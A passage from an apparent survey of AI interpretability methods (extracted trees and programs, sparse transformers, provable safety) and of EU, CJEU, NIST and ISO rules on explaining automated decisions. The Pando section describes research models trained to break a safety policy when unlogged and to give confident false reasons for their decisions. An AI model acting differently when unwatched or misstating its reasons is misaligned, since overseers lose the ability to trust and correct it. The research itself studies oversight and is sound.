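The 769-node tree is at most 16 tests deep, so a person can trace one move quickly but can't take in all 384 tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable in Lipton's sense of simulatability. They may also be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER does not optimally balance size and performance. A better search can't always help, because an extracted tree performs poorly when a tree is a poor approximation of the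 network, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out.

### From a trained network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted programs instead of trees. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. One of the tasks was adding two binary numbers, and MIPS solved it in four steps:

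1. It searched for the smallest network that learned to add without any errors in testing.
2. It rewrote the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. It recorded about 10,000 hidden states while the network was adding. They fell into four tight clusters, and four clusters can stand for two bits (two yes-or-no values). The network's behaviour then fits in a table of 16 rows, one for each combination of a cluster and the next two digits.
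4. It tried all 24 ways of matching the clusters to pairs of bits, looked for short formulas that reproduce the table, and kept the version with the shortest program.

The two bits turned out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry. At each position, the program takes the two digits and the carry from the previous position. It writes 1 if an odd number of these three values are 1, and carries 1 if at least two of them are. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1 in decimal), it starts on the right with 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next position has 1, 0 and the carry, so the program again writes 0 and carries 1. The last position has only the carry, so it writes 1, giving 100, or 4 in decimal.

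The 11-line program adds binary numbers using the method children learn for adding on paper. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for checking programs, to prove that it correctly adds any two binary numbers, though they had to do part of this work by hand.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on about half of these small networks even though they made no mistakes. It failed on some because their hidden states were too noisy to give an exact table, and on others because the network tracked a continuous quantity, as when it had to report the most frequent number.

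A program from MIPS can be short without being readable. MIPS produced two programs for adding the last five numbers in a list, one with its simplification step and one without. The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. The unsimplified one is about as long and also has five variables, but it starts them at values such as 198 and 483 and updates them with expressions such as "−b + e − x + 472".

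More recent work extends this approach to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small trained transformers into RASP, a programming language that describes the operations a transformer can carry out. The resulting programs are often short and readable. These transformers were also trained only on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, which are likely to have short programs.

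### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A language model has no single task that a program could describe, so researchers usually look for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out one particular behaviour. Circuits are hard to read in an ordinary transformer because almost every neuron connects to many others and takes part in many behaviours. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with far fewer connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

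The researchers trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

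They isolated the circuit for each task by searching for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other individual channels) that could still perform the task to a fixed standard. They froze every other node at its average value so it could not respond to the input. They measured interpretability by the average number of edges (non-zero weights connecting two nodes) in these circuits. This measure is close to the compact-form definition because it counts edges without testing whether anyone can understand the circuit.

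By this measure, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The model then outputs the matching closing mark.

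Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also read three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The most useful circuit determines whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the whole model failed in that way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

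This is good evidence that reading a circuit can help people predict a model's behaviour and find its faults. Studies of readable models that asked people to catch mistakes found little such evidence. But the readers here were the researchers who built the models, and they chose these three circuits because they looked simple.

The circuits are also less separate from the rest of the network than they look in a diagram. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, of which the task uses 9. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Someone who started from the whole network, without examples of the task, would probably have trouble finding the bracket circuit.

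Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes both the size limit and the computing requirement as unsolved.

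To get round the amount of compute that sparse models need, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with connections that translate the internal signals of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

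### Sparse models in 2026

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether single weights have a meaning outside any chosen task. The researchers deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "near verbs of speech". To test a rule on new text, they put the weight back only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, and if putting the weight back everywhere else undid at most 25%.

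In the strictest version of the test, 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had a rule that passed, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in that second model's dense counterpart and 0.4% in a standard dense model. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no short description that passes. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

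Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer but uses only eight of them at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduces 95% of that probability. For 14 of 15 other sentences, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard, with a median size of 12.

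Each of these circuits explains one prediction, so it is closer to one path through a decision tree than to the whole tree. It also isn't the only route to the answer, since "eat" still had a fifth of its original probability when Korznikov and colleagues switched off only the 11 neurons.

### Decision trees hidden in language models

Researchers usually can't tell whether a program or equation extracted from a neural network is right, because nobody knows the network's true rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the rules themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by following hidden decision trees of depth 1 to 4. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts, such as whether anyone is logging its actions, and decides whether to break a safety policy. A tree of depth 3 uses only three of the ten facts.

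An automated investigator, built from two more capable language models, saw ten of a model's decisions. In some tests it also received the output of one interpretability method. It had to write down the rule and use it to predict the model's other decisions. The best method was relevance patching, which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed to the answer. The table gives results for models that had no training in explaining themselves:

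| Depth | Tests in the tree | Accuracy, decisions only | Accuracy with relevance patching | Score for finding the deciding facts, decisions only | Same score with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% | 97% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 3 | 84% | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| 3 | 7 | 65% | 71% | 45% | 68% |
| 4 | 15 | 57% | 61% | 34% | 57% |

Relevance patching helped much more with finding the deciding facts (measured by F1 score) than with predicting decisions. The investigator often knew which facts mattered but not the exact values at which the decision changed.

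Only relevance patching and a simpler method of the same type, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each fact, reliably helped. Circuit tracing and several other methods did no better than the ten decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these methods mainly detected which fact the model was reading, not whether it affected the decision.

The researchers also trained some models to give true reasons for their decisions and others to give confident but false ones. Reading the true reasons worked as well as any interpretability method, giving the investigator 82% accuracy. Reading the false ones gave 73%, slightly below the 75% the investigator reached without any explanation. An overseer therefore can't rely on a model's reasons without knowing which kind of model it is.

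The low accuracy at depth 4 is partly due to the test. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten decisions leave at least six of them without an example. Even a program that searched only among decision trees that fit the ten decisions was right just 58% of the time. Investigators who could choose their own questions would probably do better. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the language models store their rules as trees.

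A tree with 15 tests is short enough to meet the compact-form definition, and most people would accept it under a size limit. So each model's decisions had a short description, but current methods often failed to recover it. To oversee a network through an extracted description, people need the description to be short and also need a reliable way to find it.

### Proofs in place of reading

If software can check a program, people may not need to read it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to control advanced AI in this way. They divide the work into four steps:

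1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which states exactly what the system must and must not do.
3. AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by studying the network's internal workings.
4. AI writes a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification.

A simple program then checks the proof, and secure hardware runs the code only if the proof is valid. The plan works only because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker that can verify proofs in almost any area of mathematics. Nobody has to trust the AI, because it may write the code and the proof but not the checker.

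Under this proposal, the code can be far too long for anyone to read. People only need to understand the specification and trust the checker and the hardware. For the binary adder, the specification is that the output must be the sum of the two inputs, which is easier to understand than even an 11-line program. Anyone who wants a size limit could apply it to the specification instead of the model.

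A proof can rule out faults, but it helps less with the other oversight tasks. Suppose a bank proves that its lending program never uses an applicant's religion. A rejected applicant then knows that religion was not the reason, but still doesn't know what was. Someone still has to read the program to trace or contest the decision.

Tegmark and Omohundro say that their plan depends on abilities AI did not yet have in 2023, and that the two hardest steps are turning networks into code and proving things about that code. They worry that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already be as capable as a person, which some researchers think would be too late, so they prefer to have a separate AI extract the code. MIPS, which Tegmark helped develop, is an early attempt at this, but it has worked on networks that do tasks like adding binary numbers, which is far simpler than holding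 a conversation.

They also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a system can never break a rule, a proof of that must exist. If there is no proof, there must be a way to break the rule, and a powerful AI may find it. But this argument only concerns whether a proof exists. A safe system might have only proofs that are too long to discover, and overseers could not then tell it from an unsafe one.

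### When the extract does not match the network

VIPER introduced the fault that the solver found in simplified Pong while making the tree, and the original network did not have it. This did no harm, because Bastani and colleagues meant to run the tree and could repair it. But someone who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault that the network did not have. It would be more dangerous to conclude that the network never loses from a proof about the repaired tree. The researchers say they have no way of knowing whether the network has other faults.

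A circuit can also mislead by giving the right outputs through a different computation from the one the network uses. Gao and colleagues checked for this and found that a circuit still did its task when they froze the rest of the network, and that the network did the task badly when they removed the circuit. They accept that these tests don't justify full confidence. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations.

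To trace circuits in a neural network, researchers use transcoders, which are simplified substitutes for parts of the network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small artificial network whose workings are known. Where the network computes a result in several steps, a transcoder can replace those steps with one-step shortcuts that give the same outputs. Suppose the network computes B from A and then C from B, but the extracted circuit shows C coming straight from A. An overseer who trusted that circuit would wrongly expect blocking B to have no effect on C.

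Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this problem by running only the extracted code, but they need that code to be as capable as the network. They expect no loss, because they think networks are better than ordinary programs at learning but not at carrying out what they have learned. VIPER's results support this for simple games, but on the running robot the tree scored about 4% less than the network even with 9,757 nodes.

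### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. In the pole-balancing task, a controller gets a perfect score if the pole never falls below a certain height. Bastani and colleagues found that both a network and a tree with perfect scores were unstable, meaning they did not reliably bring the pole back to rest. A correct proof that the pole stays up would not have ruled out this instability. The researchers had to train a new tree from a different kind of controller to get one they could prove stable.

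Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with goals that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials. A system that met this goal could still let in a thief with a stolen password. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to write down. A specification that covered every case might be too long for anyone to check whether it matched what people wanted.

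The specification also has to describe the world in which the system acts. Bastani and colleagues could prove that a tree never loses their simplified Pong because they had written the rules for how the ball moves. They had no such rules for the Atari version, so they couldn't prove this for it. Nobody has an exact description of the surroundings of a system that deals with people. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics might no longer apply once physicists revise their theories.

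### When there may be no short description

VIPER's trees grew from 3 nodes for balancing a pole to 9,757 for controlling a running robot, which is still a much simpler task than writing or conversation. Gao and colleagues expect that even if their method works on more capable models, the circuits for complex behaviour will be extremely large, and people may need AI to make sense of them. They also accept that such models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Suzuki and Wang's proof that no short explanation of a capable system can be completely faithful supports this possibility.

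The behaviour that matters most for safety may be among the hardest to describe. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), the forum post that announced the OpenAI paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale. He said that the circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

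Code can be long and still be proved correct, but it must have a structure that a prover can use. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so Tegmark and Omohundro rely on splitting a large program into small parts and proving things about each one. Human programmers write code in such parts, but code extracted from a network might not divide so neatly. MIPS's unsimplified program, for example, mixes five variables together for no apparent reason.

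Gao and colleagues suggest explaining only part of the network, such as the parts involved in deception or in refusing harmful requests. This would take much less work than explaining everything, and a developer could use the result as part of a larger argument that a system is safe. But the developer would have to extract the circuit using chosen examples of deception, and it might miss kinds of deception that weren't in those examples.

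## Laws, court rulings and standards

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates what people must be able to do with a model, rather than requiring the model to be small or readable. The main American and international guidance is similar. None of these texts sets a maximum number of terms, tests or parameters. The EU's highest court has also ruled that a company can't explain an automated decision just by handing over a complex formula, which is a problem for the view that a formula is interpretable because of its form.

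### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it in their work. The European Commission's online edition, which includes the amendments of July 2026, has the text of *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*.

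Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement concerns the output rather than the model. A bank can interpret a credit score without seeing the calculation if it knows what risk of default the score represents and how reliable the estimate is. Providers must also supply concise, clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but the Act does not require the model itself to be concise or clear. The instructions must include information for explaining the output only "where applicable", so the Act seems to allow systems that offer no such information.

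Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system in use to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under the Act, all of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

Of the four oversight tasks, Article 14 covers finding faults and stopping decisions most directly, and it doesn't mention working through a decision step by step. When overseers interpret an output, they may take into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that lawmakers expected some systems to be unreadable without such tools. The only number in Article 14 is the minimum of two people who must separately confirm an identification by a remote biometric system before the deployer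 acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

A small model is not enough to comply with Article 14. The article calls for overseers to detect anomalies, but in the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a two-input model's coefficients were often worse at noticing its large errors than people who couldn't. A provider might instead comply by supplying a large network with thorough tests, good documentation and a stop button. It is unclear how far this would satisfy a regulator, because the article doesn't specify how much a person has to know to "properly understand" a system's limitations.

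Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Article 86 does not require the deployer to make the whole model understandable.

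Commentators have gone beyond the text of these articles. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques as a way to meet Article 13, which doesn't name any technique. The law firm Steptoe describes an Article 86 explanation as one that gives people a foundation for exercising their rights. Article 86 doesn't include that condition, though one of the Act's recitals, which set out its purposes, has similar wording.

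### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14, partly because the standards for complying with the Act are late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the products covered by Annex I. The technical standards could still be more specific than the Act about what makes a system transparent enough.

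The Act applies to systems already in use on those dates only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. If those systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The date for Article 86 is harder to determine. In a consumer manual written before the amendments, Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) said that the right to an explanation would apply from 2 August 2026. That date formally still applies, because the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems may limit the right further. Someone refused a loan in late 2026 may therefore get little help from Article 86, although a court could interpret these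 provisions differently.

### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a related right. A company that makes certain automated decisions about someone must, on request, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

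The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't.

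Another court then had to enforce that decision and asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Administrative Court of Vienna had considered that the customer should receive, among other things, the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. According to the press release, the "mere communication of an algorithm" is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen and the legal news site Mondaq both report that, in the judgment itself, the Court ruled out both supplying only a complex mathematical formula and describing every step of the process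 in detail.

Dun & Bradstreet could have met the compact-form definition and still have failed to explain its decision to the customer, because a concise equation may be too complex for the customer to understand. The second part of the ruling is a problem for the size-threshold definition, because the Court also did not accept a detailed description of every step as an explanation, and such a description is what a person needs to simulate a model.

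The Court decided what a company must tell a person about a decision, not which models count as interpretable or which ones companies may use, so the ruling doesn't show that either definition is wrong. The word "complex" also suggests that a simple formula may be acceptable. A short list of points with a sentence about each might well be concise and intelligible enough, as long as the person can see how the company applied it to them.

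The Court also suggested that a company could explain a decision by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, a company might write, "We refused your application because of two late payments. Without them, we would have approved it." This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim test with counterfactual simulation. A company can produce such an explanation from a neural network by changing the inputs and running it again, so the ruling doesn't oblige anyone to use a readable model.

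Explaining a black box through a simpler model can be legally risky. If a company describes a small decision tree that only imitates its neural network, and the two give different results for the person who asked for an explanation, the company has described a procedure it didn't apply.

A readable formula is still useful when the company claims it is a trade secret. The company can't refuse access on that ground alone. It must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU added that national law may not contain a general rule denying access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. An expert working for the authority could check a company's explanation against a 15-term formula much more easily than against a network's weights.

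### What lawyers infer from the judgment

Lawyers disagree about whether companies now have to reveal their formulas. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) tells companies they must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. That goes further than the Court's press release, which mentions no duty to hand over a formula. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* says people have a right to know the key parameters and their influence on the assessment. This is a more natural reading, since it would be hard to explain how a company used someone's data without naming the most important inputs.

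According to Inventa, an intellectual property firm, one question put to the Court was whether a company must give a clear explanation without having to disclose a formula or the complete algorithm. The article on Mondaq compares the judgment with earlier European guidelines, which did not necessarily require companies to disclose the full algorithm. It concludes that the Court went further by finding that disclosing the full algorithm is insufficient.

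A formula that isn't enough by itself can still be part of a good explanation. The Court did not forbid companies from including one, and some applicants would want to see it.

### Interpretation and explanation in NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance rather than binding rules. Its report IR 8367, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), uses psychology research to distinguish explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as the same. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation is what the output means to a person who has to act on it, given that person's goals and knowledge.

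The report illustrates this with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

In another example, similar to the credit case, an algorithm recommends that a landlord reject a rental applicant. The explanation is that the applicant's data, put into a logistic regression with certain coefficients, give a probability of success below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and therefore looks risky. The applicant can act on this by establishing a rental history, without knowing anything about machine learning.

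Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the same information at several levels of precision and prefer to decide using the least precise level that still makes a meaningful difference. Someone who reads that the chance of rain is 6.1342% may remember only that it almost certainly won't rain, and go to the beach. A system should therefore give its users no more detail than they need for the decision. Technical staff who debug the system are most likely to benefit from knowing the mechanism.

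In these terms, the size-threshold and compact-form definitions are mainly about explanation, because they concern how easily someone can read or work through a model's mechanism. A formula could satisfy both definitions and still leave a user unsure what to do with the result. A neural network could be interpretable in Broniatowski's sense if its output had a clear meaning for the person using it.

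This suits people who want to use a system but is a weak basis for checking one. The rejected tenant has to trust that rental history was the deciding factor. Broniatowski notes that an analyst with access to the equation, and the skill to read it, could find out whether rental history contributed most. Overseers who receive only the interpretation can't check this.

The report quotes Regulation B, an American credit rule that already requires lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" for refusing credit and accurately describe the factors they "actually considered or scored". Like the CJEU's ruling, it requires the explanation to match what the lender really did but doesn't limit the size of the model.

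NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. It doesn't set a size limit for interpretable models.

### The ISO/IEC specification

In September 2025 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge that the field uses its terms inconsistently, and choose "explainability" as the general term. They define it as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so a system can be explainable to an auditor but not to an applicant. The specification covers legible models and meaningful models under separate headings, and discusses in turn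 the needs of developers, users, auditors and the people subject to a decision.

The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 comes closest of these texts to a statement about size. It defined intrinsic interpretability as a property of a model that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". A note added that a structure of millions of parameters usually isn't intelligible. This excludes large networks but doesn't settle the status of the mid-sized models that the two definitions classify differently.

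The draft also defined simulatability as people's ability to apply a model's criteria "mentally" to obtain the output. If "mentally" means without paper, this is stricter than Lipton's step-by-step version and would exclude many models that a person could work through with a calculator. The draft did not require simulatability for intrinsic interpretability.

The draft's definition of an explanation was more permissive than the CJEU's. It distinguished a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which only has to be a sufficient reason for it. Either could serve as an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses someone because of late payments but tells them their debts are too high. If debts that high would justify a refusal, the bank's statement might pass as a justification under the draft, but it would not describe the procedure the bank actually applied. A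 company could follow this definition and still break the GDPR.

### One credit formula under each text

Suppose a scoring company sells a bank a formula with 15 terms. Each term multiplies one fact about an applicant by a weight, and the bank approves anyone whose terms add up to at least 600 points. The formula has 59 symbols, so it would fit within the loosest size cap in Billa and colleagues' benchmark and meet most versions of the compact-form definition. Whether it meets the size-threshold definition depends on the version. Its 15 terms are about twice the seven items people can supposedly hold in mind, but a clerk could calculate a score in a few minutes.

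The table assumes that the formula counts as a high-risk AI system under Annex III and that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply.

| Text | Developer | Bank's overseer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Must make the score understandable to the bank and document its accuracy and risks | Receives that information | Has no right under this article |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must design the system so that people can oversee it | Must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it | Has no right under this article |
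| AI Act, Article 86 | Has no duty under this article | Works for the bank, which must explain the decision | Can learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR and C-203/22 | Must explain the logic if it is responsible for the automated decision, as Dun & Bradstreet was | May have to help the bank explain, if the bank is responsible | Can learn which data counted and how; a complex formula alone is not enough |
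| NIST IR 8367 | Needs the weights and the threshold | Needs the meaning of the score, and the weights if trained to use them | Needs to know what the refusal means and what to do next |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Can use explanations to find and fix bugs | Can use explanations to decide how far to rely on the score | Needs reasons in a form that applicants can comprehend |

Under the draft's wording, the formula would probably be intrinsically interpretable if people can understand its inputs. It would not be simulatable for most people, because few can multiply and add 15 terms in their heads.

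The formula's length has no direct legal effect for the developer. The same articles would apply to a 200-term version or a neural network. The short version is easier to debug, document and explain to a court.

The bank's overseer needs information that the formula doesn't contain. If the developer fitted the formula only to data from people with regular salaries, it may be unreliable for the self-employed, and the overseer couldn't tell this from the 15 weights. Article 13 requires the developer to document known circumstances that affect accuracy, and Article 14 requires the overseer to understand them. An overseer who can add up the points but doesn't know about this weakness will have trouble deciding when to override the score.

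Elena applies for a loan and scores 570. Two late payments each lowered her score by 20 points. Sending her only the formula's 15 weights would be legally risky for the bank, because a court might consider the formula complex. The bank could write a better letter by listing the facts that counted, explaining roughly how each one affects the score, and adding that without the late payments she would have scored 610 and got the loan.

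Elena then discovers that one of the late payments is a mistake. She can't tell from the letter whether correcting it would be enough. It would not, because her score would rise only to 590. Paying off €500 of debt would add another 10 points, so doing both would bring her to exactly 600. The bank could have mentioned this combination, but 15 inputs form 105 pairs, and a letter covering them all would no longer be concise. With the formula, Elena could work it out herself.

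The letter is the better explanation for most applicants, but the formula is more useful to someone who wants to check the bank's arithmetic or plan a new application. If the bank sent both, Elena would have the kind of explanation the Court described and a way to test it, although the bank might have to reveal what the scoring company considers a trade secret.
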